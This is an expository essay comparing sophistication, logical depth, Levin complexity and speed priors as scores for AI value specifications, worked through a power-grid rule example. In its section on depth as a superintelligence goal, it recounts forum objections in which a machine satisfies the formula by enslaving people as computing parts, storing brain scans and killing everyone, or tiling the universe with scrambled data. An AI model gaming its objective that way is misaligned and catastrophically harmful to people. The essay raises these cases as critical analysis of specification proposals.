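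Such times are enormous. A computer running at a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would by now have performed about 2^118 steps. Writing 118 takes seven bits and writing 31 takes five, so changing the exponent in the clocked program from 31 to 118 adds two bits to its length. If the significance level allows for the clock, any specification whose shortest program someone could run to the end has a sophistication of at most 62 bits on our reference machine.

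The longest time that any halting program of at most s bits runs is the Busy Beaver function, BB(s). It grows faster than any computable function. Anyone who knew BB(s) could decide which programs of up to s bits ever halt, by running each of them for BB(s) steps and concluding that those still running will never stop. If x has sophistication s, its short programs run for roughly this long, so a person who ran one to the end and counted the steps could solve the halting problem for programs of nearly s bits. (This link to running time is also why Antunes and colleagues can prove that sophistication equals a rescaled form of logical depth, up to logarithmic terms.)

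Kolmogorov asked whether some strings are typical only of sets that are nearly as complex as the strings are long, and later work showed that such strings exist. Almost all the information in them is meaningful, according to *Meaningful Information*, and the simplest explanation of such a string is the string itself. Kolmogorov questioned whether they could occur in nature.

No one can prove that a particular string has very high sophistication. The Berry paradox again explains why, this time applied to a program that searches the proofs of a sound mathematical theory. Suppose a program of about 10,000 bits found a proof that some string has sophistication above 20,000 bits, and printed that string. The string's Kolmogorov complexity would then be at most about 10,000 bits. Sophistication cannot exceed Kolmogorov complexity by more than a few bits, so the proof would be wrong, which a sound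 theory rules out. A richer theory has a longer search program, which raises the threshold but doesn't remove it.

A minimum sophistication requirement looked useful against the padded proxy. Under the strict definition, though, it would reject every usable specification unless the minimum were so low that it accepted them all.

### The choice of significance level

Setting the significance level below 60 bits might exclude the clocked program, but the score would then depend on small differences in how many bits each kind of description takes. Sophistication is very sensitive to such differences.

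Antunes and colleagues prove that for some constant e, and for every large enough c, there are infinitely many strings x such that

soph_c(x) − soph_{c + e log c}(x) ≥ ¾ |x|.

The increase in the significance level, e log c, does not depend on the length of the string. For a string as long as one of our verdict tables, a drop of this size would be more than 786,000 bits.

The proof constructs x by elimination. The procedure lists all strings slightly longer than some number k, runs all programs in parallel, and crosses off any string that a program shorter than k − c prints. Once a model shorter than k − c has halted on all sufficiently short data, the procedure also crosses off every string the model produces from those data. A counting argument shows that at least one string is never crossed off, and x is the first such string. By construction, x has no small model at the lower significance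 level. Yet its complexity is only about k − c, because a program can compute x from the number of times the first remaining string changed.

At the slightly higher level, a small model qualifies because the point where p ends and d begins carries information. If p contains the first i bits of x, its length determines i, and i can encode the last few bits of x without using extra bits. This saves about log k bits, enough to admit a model of about k/8 bits.

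The trick seems to depend on the definition not counting the bits needed to mark the end of p, but Antunes and colleagues note that a version that counts them is unstable too. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of the significance level, not a single number. An earlier proposal, coarse sophistication, adds the significance level to the score as a penalty to make it more stable, but a critic they cite argues that slightly changing the penalty's weight can again change the score drastically.

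The strings in the theorem are contrived, and nothing suggests that N is one of them. But a milder version of the problem affects ordinary rules, even with the restricted class of models. Suppose one of the engineers' considerations takes 150 bits to state and changes the verdict in only ten cases. Listing ten cases takes 10 × 20 − log₂(10!) ≈ 178 bits. At a significance level below 28 bits the consideration counts as structure. At 28 bits or more it counts as noise, which lowers N's sophistication from 2,000 to 1,850. If the consideration changed only five cases, listing them would take 93 bits, fewer than the 150 needed to state it, so even the shortest program would store it as a list of exceptions. Considerations that matter only in rare cases therefore look just like arbitrary exceptions, and a capable agent is most likely to cause trouble in rare cases.

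### Can anyone fix the definition?

*Two Problems for Sophistication* (2015), the paper that accompanies the talk, concludes that "it may be impossible to objectively quantify the sophistication" of data. Bloem and colleagues base this on three requirements that Kolmogorov complexity meets or that any measure of structure should meet. A sophistication score should measure structural information. Both the score and its difference from Kolmogorov complexity should have no upper limit, because if the difference had one, the two measures would be the same apart from a constant. Finally, the score should not depend much on the choice of reference machine.

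Some versions of sophistication fail because they measure a model by the length of its name on the reference machine. A universal machine can name other machines very wastefully, like one Bloem and colleagues describe that requires 2^i zeros to select machine number i. On that machine, a model that would normally take 400 bits would need more storage than the observable universe contains. Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes, because a program can first select a more efficient universal machine and run on that. But if that second universal machine counts as a model, every string has the same small sophistication. Otherwise, the scores depend on how wasteful the reference machine's names are.

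The natural fix is to measure a model by the length of its shortest description, which changes by at most a constant between machines. Two problems remain. The first is underfitting, where too much information ends up in the data. The clocked program is the main example. Bloem and colleagues say underfitting affects every known version of sophistication.

The second problem is overfitting, where the model contains the whole string. On some universal machines, every model except "print exactly this string" takes a fixed number of extra bits. Suppose that number is 1,000 and the significance level is 100 bits. G's natural division into N and a list of exceptions then takes about 4,475 bits, too many to qualify, so the model must contain all of G. G's sophistication is therefore 3,475 bits, the same as its Kolmogorov complexity. On an ordinary machine, it is about 2,000 with the restricted class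 of models and at most 60 with the clocked program.

The reply that nobody would choose a machine with such a penalty works less well for sophistication than for Kolmogorov complexity, where it worked fairly well because a machine has to be contrived to hide random exceptions. One reason is that a fixed change in description lengths changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, but it can add or remove a qualifying model and so change sophistication by any amount. The other is that the clocked program needs no contrivance, since most programming languages can run another program with a time limit in a few lines. Bloem and colleagues admit that their arguments for giving up on the whole idea are informal, and say that they would be happy to be wrong, but their objections to the existing definitions seem decisive to me.

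### Who decides what counts as a regularity

The restricted class of models gave sensible scores, so one could keep the restriction and admit that it was a choice. This is essentially how effective complexity works. Gell-Mann and Lloyd say that a technical definition needs a formal way to distinguish regularities from features "treated as random or incidental". This wording allows for someone to choose which features to treat that way.

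The philosopher James McAllister argues in *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content* (2003) that effective complexity is fatally flawed because a string has no unique value of it. If the string is a set of measurements, the value depends on the investigators' practical and cognitive interests. For example, a record of hourly temperatures contains a daily cycle, a yearly cycle and perhaps a slow warming trend, and a person planning tomorrow's electricity supply may reasonably regard the trend as incidental. If the string has no physical interpretation, McAllister says its effective complexity is close to zero, equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the extra criterion used to pick out the regularities. Underfitting produces the first of these results and overfitting the second.

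Gell-Mann and Lloyd's formal answer is to place two conditions on Q, which require a nearly minimal total and a typical string. The clocked program shows that these conditions allow too many models. Céspedes and Fuentes (2019), in *Effective complexity*, instead accept that the value is not unique, but argue that it could be once somebody has specified the context properly. Effective complexity would then give information about the context of the investigation as well as the object. This position is reasonable for a scientist who can say what a study is about.

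This is more of a problem for a test of value specifications, because here the context includes what people value. Suppose G's 100 reversed verdicts came from promises that the engineers made to particular hospitals, rather than from a lottery, and that the promises follow no pattern in the twenty recorded facts. The verdict table could be identical, even though the exceptions would no longer be arbitrary but among the considerations that the engineers care about most. No function of the table can distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to make a value judgement about whether the exceptions are structure or noise.

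The judgement may still be much smaller than the one it replaces. Suppose the engineers can't say which outcomes are good but are sure that only twelve of the twenty facts matter. The cases then fall into 4,096 groups of 256, and all the cases in a group should get the same verdict. A computer can check this quickly without knowing the correct verdicts. It would find nearly all of G's exceptions, and the single loophole in L, because each would be the only case in its group with a different verdict. P would pass if it uses only the twelve facts, and so would any broad exception that depends only on them.

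This check is more useful than any of the formal scores in this section, but it works only if the engineers are right about which facts matter. If they left out whether the sensors are switched on, because nobody had ever switched them off, the check would require the table to give the same verdict whether or not an agent had disabled the sensors.

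## Logical depth: counting the work behind an object

Sophistication fails on the clocked program because it ignores running time. Logical depth counts the steps. Charles Bennett described it in "Logical depth and physical complexity", his chapter in the 1988 book *The Universal Turing Machine*. His abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines an object's depth as the time a standard universal computer needs to generate it from a random input.

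### An object's plausible origin

Bennett treats a program for an object as a hypothesis about where the object came from. Occam's razor favours short hypotheses, and here the razor has a numerical form. If two programs print the same string and one is 50 bits longer, random input is 2^50 times less likely to contain the longer one. Only programs nearly as short as the shortest one are plausible origins, and depth is the time that the quickest of them takes. Antunes and colleagues write this as

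depth_c(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ C(x) + c },

where time(p) is the number of steps that p runs before it halts and c is the significance level. If c were zero, a program one bit longer than the shortest but a thousand times faster would not count, and depth would hang on accidents of the programming language. Bennett's own version has a slightly different condition. It requires that p be incompressible, meaning that no program more than c bits shorter than p can print p itself. Antunes and colleagues show that the two versions are close enough for their results.

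A string of coin tosses is shallow under either version. A random verdict table has no program much shorter than the one that copies it out, so copying is its most plausible origin, and that takes only about 2^20 steps. A table that marks every case as good comes from a short loop, which takes about as long. No table can be shallower than these two, because a computer needs about 2^20 steps to write a million bits. A deep string must have a short description that takes a long time to carry out. One example is a string whose i-th digit records whether the i-th puzzle in a list of logical puzzles has a solution. A short program can print it by trying every possible answer to every puzzle, but nobody knows a fast way to produce it.

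An object can have a long history and still be shallow. The molecules of a gas may have bounced around for years, but a program that reproduces their exact arrangement by simulating those years has to contain the exact number of steps to simulate. If the gas has mixed for long enough, writing that number takes about as many bits as writing the arrangement itself. The program that simulates the true history is then no more plausible than one that prints the arrangement, so the gas is shallow.

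Bennett returned to the definition in a blog post, *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), where he calls the number of steps the "quantifier" of an object's nontriviality and the number of bits its "certifier". For example, the program for the natural rule N takes 2^30 steps. Copying out N's table takes only 2^20 steps, but the copying program is 1,046,576 bits longer. Claiming that the table came from copying means accepting a coincidence with odds of 2^1,046,576 to 1 against. If no other programs are worth considering, as the example stipulates, the table is very strong evidence that 2^30 steps of work went into it.

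### The slow growth law

Bennett proved the slow growth law, which states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. According to the blog post, any mathematical definition of organised complexity that lacked such a law would seem problematic.

The deterministic half follows easily from Bennett's version of the definition. Suppose x is shallow, so some incompressible program p prints it quickly, and a converter of k bits quickly turns x into y. Running p and then the converter prints y in the sum of their two times. The combined program is only about k bits longer than p, and since p is incompressible, nobody can shorten the combination by much more than k bits. So y is shallow too, at a significance level about k bits looser. The converter's length matters because a long enough converter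 could contain all of y and print it from any input.

Bennett (1994) illustrates the law with a bottle of sterile nutrient. If somebody adds a few bacteria, the nutrient soon turns into more bacteria, much as a seed crystal makes a supersaturated solution crystallise. Free energy decreases in both cases, so the second law of thermodynamics allows the change. It would also allow the nutrient to turn into bacteria without any added bacteria, but nobody expects this. Bennett concludes that there must be another law that prevents complexity from increasing quickly but allows it to increase slowly, as it did over the geological time in which life began.

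Under the law, a supplier of specifications can't fake deliberation by running a short script for a few seconds to turn a shallow table into a deep one. But copying is quick, so a supplier who already has one deep table can sell any number of copies. The law also doesn't limit what a supplier can do slowly.

### Depth on the power grid

The following scores use a significance level of 100 bits. A program that goes through the cases in order can handle a list of exceptions by comparing each case with the next entry on the list, which we count as one extra step per case.

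| Table | Shortest program in bits | Depth in steps |
|---|---|---|
| N, the natural rule | 2,000 | 2^30 |
| P, the short proxy | 200 | 2^21 |
| G, N with 100 arbitrary exceptions | about 3,475 | about 2^30 |
| L, N with one loophole | about 2,020 | about 2^30 |
| P with 125 arbitrary exceptions | about 2,005 | about 3 × 2^20 |
| Random table | about 2^20 | about 2^20 |

If we treat depth as a merit, N beats P by a factor of 512, whereas P came out ahead by 1,800 bits under a penalty on description length. Padding brought P's length up to N's, but it adds only one step per case, so the padded table is still more than 300 times shallower than N. Depth is therefore more useful here than length for a designer who wants to reject rules that are too simple.

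Depth doesn't detect the faults that length detected well. Adding one comparison to 1,024 steps raises the depth of G and L by less than 0.1%, which is too little to reveal either the hundred exceptions or the loophole.

The advantage over P also depends heavily on the stipulated running times. If the engineers' considerations amounted to a weighted sum of the twenty facts, N might need only 50 steps per case and would be much closer to P in depth. A proxy can also be slow. For example, a rule could spend a million steps per case on a detailed simulation of the grid, then mark the case as good whenever the simulated log shows no outage. Like P, this rule ignores most of what the engineers care about, but if there is no faster way to get the same verdicts, it is about a thousand times deeper than N. Depth distinguishes rules by how slow they are, so it separates N from P only because the example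 makes the natural rule slower.

The steps also don't measure the thought that went into the rule. N's 2,000-bit program is itself a shallow string. If a much shorter program could print it, then printing N's program and running it would give a shorter program for the table, which contradicts the assumption that N's program is the shortest. The quickest plausible origin of those 2,000 bits is therefore to copy them, which takes about 2,000 steps. Whether the engineers argued about the rule for ten years or picked it at random, the table's depth is 2^30, because that is the work of applying the rule to a million cases.

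Depth is also hard to estimate. A program that prints a table sets an upper limit on the table's Kolmogorov complexity, but its running time doesn't set a limit on the table's depth in either direction. The program may be too long to qualify, and then the true depth could be far greater than its running time. Or a program of the same length may print the table much faster. If an auditor finds an algorithm for N's rule that is faster than the old one without being longer, N is shallower than previously thought.

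### Pointless work

An idle loop at the start of P's program would not make P deeper, because the program without the loop is shorter and faster. Extra work adds depth only if it affects the output, which is easy to arrange.

We can build a new table from P by replacing its verdicts on a block of 1,000 consecutive cases with the output of a scrambling procedure, repeated enough times that the whole block takes 2^50 steps. At a billion steps per second, this is about 13 days. If the instructions for the block take 300 bits, the program is 500 bits long. Storing the 1,000 verdicts would take about 1,000 bits, so a program that stores them is too long to qualify at a significance level of 100. If the scrambling has no shortcut, the new table has a depth of about 2^50, a million times that of N. It still agrees with P on at least 99.9% of cases, and its verdicts on the rest are effectively random.

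Depth doesn't count slow work that settles only a few verdicts. If the work settles 50 verdicts, a program can store them in 50 bits and skip the work, and at a significance level of 100 bits this program is short enough to qualify. Suppose the engineers' rule uses a long safety analysis in 50 rare cases and a quick formula in all others. The analysis adds nothing to the rule's depth, even if those cases matter most.

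These examples count against using depth as a measure of merit. In *Universal ethics*, Delahaye and Vidal argue that objects have intrinsic value when they result from a long computational history and display organised complexity, for which they consider logical depth a satisfactory measure. From this they derive imperatives to preserve, augment and recursively promote organised complexity. This view is appealing when applied to a rainforest or a library, which are hard to replace. However, the result of the 13 days of scrambling also has a long computational history and is deep by Bennett's definition. An ethics based on depth needs a further reason to value the rainforest or library and not the scrambled result, and much of the moral justification would then come from that reason.

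### Depth and sophistication on one scale

Sophistication is a number of bits and depth is a number of steps. To compare them, Antunes and colleagues convert steps into bits with the inverse Busy Beaver function,

bb(t) = min { |p| : U(p) halts and time(p) ≥ t },

which is the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then halts. The Busy Beaver function turns a program length into a running time, and bb goes the other way. The rescaled depth of x is bb(depth_c(x)).

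Their theorem says that rescaled depth and sophistication are equal up to logarithmic terms. For some constant e, every significance level c and every long enough string x,

- bb(depth_{c + e log |x|}(x)) ≤ soph_c(x) + e log |x|, and
- soph_{c + e log |x|}(x) ≤ bb(depth_c(x)) + e log |x|.

The logarithm appears twice in each line, once as an allowance in the score and once as an allowance in the significance level.

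For the first inequality, suppose x has a small model, a program p that halts on all data and prints x when given the data d. A second program can run p on every data string of the same length as d and record the longest running time. It needs only p and the length of d, so it is hardly longer than p. It also runs for at least as long as p takes to print x. A small model therefore implies a running time that few bits can describe.

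The second inequality starts from a program of k bits that prints x within a time that l bits can describe. We list the outputs of all k-bit programs in order of running time and put a marker in the list whenever an l-bit program halts. The markers cut the list into segments. The segment containing x is the model, and x's position in it is the data. There are at most 2^l markers, so the segment's number takes at most l bits. If the segment contains 2^m strings, the position takes m bits. The whole list has at most 2^k strings, so no more than 2^(k−m) segments can be that long, and identifying one of them takes at most k − m bits. The model and data together therefore need at most about k bits, the length of the original program. The clocked program uses a cruder version of this idea, which adds the l bits of the time limit to the total.

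For the power grid, the rescaling removes nearly all the differences in depth. Like the clocked program, a program that idles for a set time needs only a few bits for the exponent: five for both 2^30 and 2^21, and six for the scrambled table's 2^50. So the factor of 512 between N and P disappears, and the factor of a million between the scrambled table and N shrinks to about one bit. The theorem holds only up to some multiple of the logarithm of our tables' length, which is 20, so even differences much larger than one bit fall within its margin of error.

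This is how depth can separate N from P although strict sophistication can't. Every running time short enough for anyone to wait for falls within the lowest few bits of the rescaled range.

Antunes and colleagues also show that the allowance in the significance level can't be a constant. For every large enough l, there are infinitely many strings whose rescaled depth at significance level l is nearly as large as their length, while their sophistication at significance level zero stays below a bound that doesn't depend on their length. So even after the rescaling, an auditor can't infer one score from the other at the same significance level.

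### Depth as a goal for a superintelligence

The LessWrong forum post *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* proposes using depth as the specification itself, rather than as a score for one. The post was written shortly after a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and seeks a goal for a "supercontroller", a machine that is extremely good at optimising some function of what it perceives. A machine that maximises paperclips would end human history. The proposed goal is an abstract function that is meant to keep that history going without spelling out what people value.

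Let h be a description of humanity when the machine is switched on, and let u be a description of the universe at some future time. D(u) is the depth of u. D(u/h) is its relative depth, the least time in which a program that can read h, and that is incompressible even given h, produces u. The original proposal was to maximise D(u/h)/D(u). The author expected this to penalise any computation that did not take humanity as its input, perhaps so severely that the machine would become needlessly hostile to extraterrestrial life.

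A commenter called Manfred asked why the resulting future should contain people living their lives. He suggested that the machine could build a human brain whose neurons fire in a pattern that encodes a very deep result, the running times of programs. The author replied that such a universe would have a very large D(u), which is in the denominator, so its score would be low. Manfred accepted that he had overlooked the denominator but thought a "human" that encodes deep results instead of living might still score very well, depending on how one filled in the details.

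He then suggested that the machine could enslave humanity as the parts of a giant computer, since enough people following simple instructions can carry out any computation. The author answered that the depth of this computer's results would owe little to its parts being human, and contrasted it with a world where everybody makes elaborate art about the human condition, in which humanity would be the algorithm rather than a cog in it. But Manfred saw no reason why the two worlds should differ in depth when described in terms of fundamental physics. The author began to doubt the mathematics and changed the formula to (D(h) + D(u/h))/D(u).

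Manfred's next argument used a one-time pad, a secret list of random bits that Alice shares with her colleagues. Alice encrypts a deep message by flipping each bit where the pad has a 1, then sends the result. Bob, who lacks the pad, sees a string that looks random, and random strings are shallow. Alice's colleagues, who have the pad, can see that the string is deep. If h serves as the pad, the machine can fill the universe with something that looks like noise and has a small D(u) but a very large D(u/h). Both ratios would then be enormous, but the universe need not contain anything resembling human life.

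The author replied that a pad is shallow and incompressible whereas humanity is deep, and that adding a shallow, incompressible string to the input should leave the depth of the output unchanged. This is true when the output is unrelated to the pad, but Alice made her output from it. A deep h doesn't help either, because any detailed record of human history contains many accidents, such as the exact sequence of chance mutations in people's DNA, and these could serve as a pad. The author conceded that something was "seriously wrong" with the formulas, and towards the end of the discussion suggested maximising D(u) − D(u/h), which "is like the opposite" of the original proposal.

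An example shows how wrong the ratios were. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that D(h) is 600 and that two possible futures each have a depth of 1,000. One continues human civilisation, so knowing h saves all 600 units of work. The other does not build on human civilisation at all, so knowing h saves none.

| Formula to maximise | Human future | Alien future |
|---|---|---|
| D(u/h)/D(u) | 0.4 | 1 |
| (D(h) + D(u/h))/D(u) | 1 | 1.6 |
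| D(u) − D(u/h) | 600 | 0 |

Both ratios favour the future without people, even before anyone thinks of a clever trick.

A second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, defends the difference with roughly the following comparison. In one future, the processes that make up human life continue for another couple of thousand years. In the other, crystals cover the Earth and power the production of self-replicating goo. If we compare the two futures at moments when they are equally deep, knowing h helps to compute the human one but not the crystal one. The one-time pad no longer works, because its noise has a small D(u) and a large D(u/h), which makes the difference negative.

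But the difference has an upper limit. In the first discussion, the author offered a rough rule that D(u/h) is greater than D(u) − D(h), since one way to produce u is to produce h and continue from there. So D(u) − D(u/h) is less than D(h) for any future. The human future in the table has already reached this limit of 600 units. A universe with an exact record of h in a vault and no living people very nearly reaches it too, because producing the record from scratch takes 600 units and copying it from h takes almost none.

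In the first discussion, a commenter described something like this vault, asking why the machine would not scan everyone's brain, store the data in a secure facility and then kill everyone. The author thought that starting anew would waste the computation humanity had already done, but that a measure protecting humanity until some later time would still count as maintaining human existence, like freezing the ill until a cure exists. On that reading, the vault may count as a success even though few people would choose it.

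Another commenter on the second post suggested that the machine would take h, apply a hash function (a procedure that scrambles data) repeatedly, and tile the universe with the result. The author replied that tiling would limit the universe's depth, and asked whether the scrambled data would be random. The upper limit strengthens the commenter's objection. If the scrambling loses no information about h, producing the result from scratch takes the work behind h plus the work of scrambling, while producing it from h takes only the scrambling. The difference is again D(h), the same as for a flourishing civilisation, so the machine has no reason under the formula to prefer the civilisation.

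A third objection is that the proposal depends almost entirely on h. If somebody can write down a description that includes everything important about humanity, a designer could just tell the machine not to let that cease to exist. The author replied that nobody knows how to specify what is essential about people, but that a description including anything possibly relevant is more feasible. The commenter pointed out that the simpler instruction could use the same description. The second post also offers a variant that replaces the least running time with a weighted average over all programs. This is meant to protect slower human processes, such as working out what humanity would want on reflection, but the author acknowledges that it would only marginally favour futures in which those processes continue.

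In perhaps the most useful objection, a commenter imagined two outcomes that differ only in whether he stubs his toe a minute from now, and saw no reason why the formula should rank them correctly. The author replied that the formula was only meant to preserve human existence, which stubbed toes don't threaten. The commenter answered that preserving existence is the harder problem, because it requires ranking one outcome correctly against everything a powerful and creative machine might come up with.

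The author has a point, since a rule such as "keep at least a billion people alive" doesn't cover toes either, and that doesn't make it useless. But the commenter added that nobody could test the formula on a weak machine, because it would give such a machine no reason to improve anyone's life. People would have to give the formula to a very powerful machine and hope it worked. A specification that ranks small harms correctly at least gives its designers a chance to find mistakes while they are still small.

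### Real patterns and gerrymandered categories

Philosophers of science have also used depth to decide which patterns in a dataset are real. This comes close to the original hope for specifications, because a criterion for real patterns should exclude categories like "grue".

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in 1991 that data contain a pattern whenever there is a more efficient way to describe them than bit by bit. James Ladyman and Don Ross made this criterion stricter in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They require a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions, and to carry information about the data in an encoding with less logical depth than a bit-by-bit record. The pattern also must not be redundant, meaning that our description of the world would be incomplete without it.

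The condition on depth can mean two things for our verdict tables, and neither excludes G without also excluding N. If it compares the depths of the strings themselves, N passes because its program is shallow and its table is deep. G passes too, because its program is just as incompressible and its table just as deep. If the condition instead compares the time needed to recover the data, the bit-by-bit record is much faster, since copying takes 2^20 steps, and N, G and P all fail. Either way, the condition treats the natural rule and the gerrymandered one alike because, as in the power grid example, a list of exceptions adds almost no running time. Similarly, "grue" passes or fails together with "green" because checking a date is quick.

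The condition on redundancy does better, at least in intention. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, construct a model in which Ladyman and Ross's criterion fails to enforce its own ban on redundant patterns. They propose a replacement based on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string given another string as input. If the data are the engineers' true verdicts, N accounts for all of them and G adds nothing, so a working ban on redundancy would exclude G. But for an auditor who has only G's table, the data are the verdicts in that table. N gets 100 of them wrong, so leaving out the exceptions loses information.

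Suñé and Martínez also warn against discarding whatever looks like noise. The worm *C. elegans* has stretches of DNA in which clusters of two particular bases recur about every ten positions. The spacing and the choice of bases may be partly accidental, but the clusters seem to affect how certain genes work, so biologists count the accidental details as part of the pattern. Similarly, the exceptions that reflect the engineers' promises to particular hospitals look arbitrary in the table, but they are part of what the rule is for.

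James McAllister, who also criticised effective complexity, rejects any attempt to sort real patterns from spurious ones. *Is any pattern nonreal?* (McAllister 2026) starts from the fact that anyone can split a dataset into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways, and that scientists make good use of several at once. In measurements of sea height, one pattern is a bulge that makes the equator about twenty kilometres higher than the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. Another puts the sea around Iceland about 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka, because of uneven gravity. A third makes the Pacific end of the Panama Canal about 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic end, and is related to factors such as tides, winds and water density. Someone studying one of these patterns treats the others as noise.

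McAllister argues that a criterion for real patterns must not assume which structures the world contains, since the criterion is meant to help us find that out. He thinks the criteria of Dennett, Ladyman and Ross are insufficient under this restriction, and concludes that if any pattern is real, all patterns are. One can resist this conclusion, since projectibility surely matters in science, where new data keep arriving and can refute a bad prediction. The prediction that all emeralds are "grue", for example, will fail as soon as somebody examines an emerald after the chosen date. An auditor can't test a verdict table this way, because it already lists a verdict for every case. The only new data that could show an exception to be a mistake are the engineers' own judgments about that case.

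## Levin complexity and speed priors: charging for computation time

Logical depth treats running time as evidence of work. A long running time also makes a rule harder to apply, but Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time. A 2,000-bit program that answers at once gets the same score as one that runs for longer than the age of the universe.

In 1965 Kolmogorov suggested capping the running time. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x in at most t steps. Semenov and colleagues show how far this can exceed the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity K(x). With a cap of 2^60 steps, for example, let x be the alphabetically first million-bit string that no program shorter than a million bits prints within the cap. Then K^t(x) is at least a million bits. But x has a short definition, and a small program can find it by running every program shorter than a million bits up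 to the cap, so K(x) is tiny. This small program takes extremely long to finish, because it has to run about 2^1,000,000 others.

In a more familiar example, the computer scientist Leonard Adleman pointed out in 1979 that 2^136 + 1 and its largest prime factor both have very short descriptions. The first is easy to compute from its description, but computing the second requires factoring a 41-digit number.

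A small change in the cap can make a score jump. On the power grid, the natural rule N scores 2,000 bits under any cap of 2^30 steps or more. If the cap is one step below 2^30, N's program no longer qualifies, and the only program left copies out the stored table, so the score rises to over a million bits. Somebody has to choose the cap, and the same computation takes different numbers of steps on different machines.

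### Levin complexity and universal search

Leonid Levin, who studied under Kolmogorov, replaced the cap with a price. Levin complexity is

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x },

where time(p) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs the same as adding one bit to the program.

This trade-off between program length and running time comes from a procedure called universal search, which solves problems whose solutions are easy to check. Factoring a number is one example, since we can check an answer by multiplying. Universal search runs all programs side by side, gives each program p a fraction 2^−|p| of the computing time, and checks every output until one passes. If p finds a solution in t steps, the search finds one after at most about 2^|p| × t steps. The logarithm of this number is |p| + log₂ t, so Kt measures how long it takes to find something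 by trying every program. An extra bit halves a program's share of the time, which delays its answer as much as halving its speed would.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because we can discard any program once it has run too long to beat the best score so far. This helps very little in practice. Showing that no program scores below the proxy P's 221 would take more than 2^220 steps, and a very fast computer could have performed only about 2^118 since the Big Bang.

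The search also needs a way to check solutions, which is what designers of value specifications lack. The engineers could require a candidate rule to match their own verdicts on a sample of cases. But if the sample contains only ordinary cases, P passes as well as N, and the search would reach P sooner by a factor of about 2^1,809. (Neither search could finish in practice.)

### What the mild charge changes

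N's program is 2,000 bits long and takes 2^30 steps, so its Kt is 2,030. Kt is 200 + 21 = 221 for P, about 2,050 for L, the table with one loophole, and about 3,505 for G, the table with 100 arbitrary exceptions. The order by Kt is the same as the order by description length.

This result doesn't depend on the exact numbers stipulated. Any program needs at least 2^20 steps to write out the table, and nobody could have run one for more than about 2^118 steps, so the time penalty for a usable specification is between 20 and 118 bits. The penalty can reverse the order of two specifications only if their lengths differ by less than 98 bits. N is 1,800 bits longer than P, so their order stays the same.

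Counting time moves the scores slightly in the wrong direction. P is faster than N as well as shorter, so its lead grows to 1,809 bits. The padded proxy (P with 125 random exceptions) was about 5 bits longer than N, but it now scores about 2,027, slightly better than N, because it runs faster. One loophole adds 20 bits to a rule's Kt, as does taking a million times as long. A fast rule with one loophole can therefore tie with a slow rule of the same basic length that has none.

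Kt also does little to help Arbital's version of the complexity of value thesis, which had to set aside a tiny machine that re-runs evolutionary histories until it finds a species like ours. If that machine took 2^200 steps (an invented figure), nobody could run it, yet its running time would add only 200 bits to its 1,700-bit length.

### Schmidhuber's speed prior

A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before any data arrive. Solomonoff's prior corresponds to Kolmogorov complexity and is a version of the algorithmic probability that Müller studied. No program can compute it, and it gives high probability to strings that have short programs but take an extremely long time to produce. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed an alternative in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and published it as the "speed prior" in 2002.

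Schmidhuber starts by looking for the fastest way to compute everything. One simple method lists all programs and gives the first every second step, the second every second remaining step, and so on. This is very slow for programs far down the list, since the 1,000th gets only one step in 2^1,000. Schmidhuber's algorithm, FAST, divides the time by program length instead. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 5, each one-bit program gets 16 steps, each two-bit program gets 8, and each five-bit program gets 1. Every length gets the same total of 32 steps, because each additional bit doubles the number of programs and halves the steps each one gets.

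A program of length |p| that needs t steps finishes in phase i if t ≤ 2^(i−|p|), or equivalently |p| + log₂ t ≤ i. A string therefore first appears in the phase given by its Kt, rounded up. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives 2^(k+1) steps as the work needed to reach every string with Kt of at most k. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) count 2^(k+1)(k−1) + 2 steps in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. The smaller count is right if no program is a prefix of another, because the programs' shares of the time then add up to at most one.

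To turn the phases into probabilities, Schmidhuber postulates that all the strings that the fastest method can't compute within time t should together have a probability inversely proportional to t. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so it should get half the weight. Within a phase, a program has the usual weight 2^−|p|, the chance of producing its bits by tossing a coin. The speed prior is

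S(x) = Σᵢ 2^−i × Σ 2^−|p|,

where the inner sum is over the programs that print x, or a string that begins with x, in phase i.

We can also sample from this prior directly. We toss a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes i tosses, we set a budget of 2^i steps. We then run the computer, and whenever it needs an input bit, we toss the coin to choose the bit and halve the budget. We stop when the budget runs out. Half of all runs start with a budget of two steps, but a few start with enormous budgets, and the expected running time is infinite.

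Schmidhuber's *The New AI* restates the idea and contrasts the speed prior, which is based on the fastest description, with measures based on the shortest. But length still matters a great deal. Filan and colleagues show that a program p contributes 2^(−2|p|)/time(p) to S, up to a constant factor. Length counts twice because a longer program gets less time, and so finishes in a later phase, and because its bits are less likely to come up. The score for N is therefore 2 × 2,000 + 30 = 4,030 bits, compared with 421 for P, about 4,070 for L and about 6,980 for G. Relative to length, Schmidhuber's prior penalizes time even less than Kt does.

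### A variant with better guarantees

Filan and colleagues propose a variant that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / time(p),

where the sum is over all programs that print x or a string that begins with it. If one program dominates the sum, x has a probability of about 2^−Kt(x). The variant keeps two properties of Schmidhuber's prior. The strings that no program can compute within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t, and for long sequences, programs much slower than the fastest ones contribute almost nothing.

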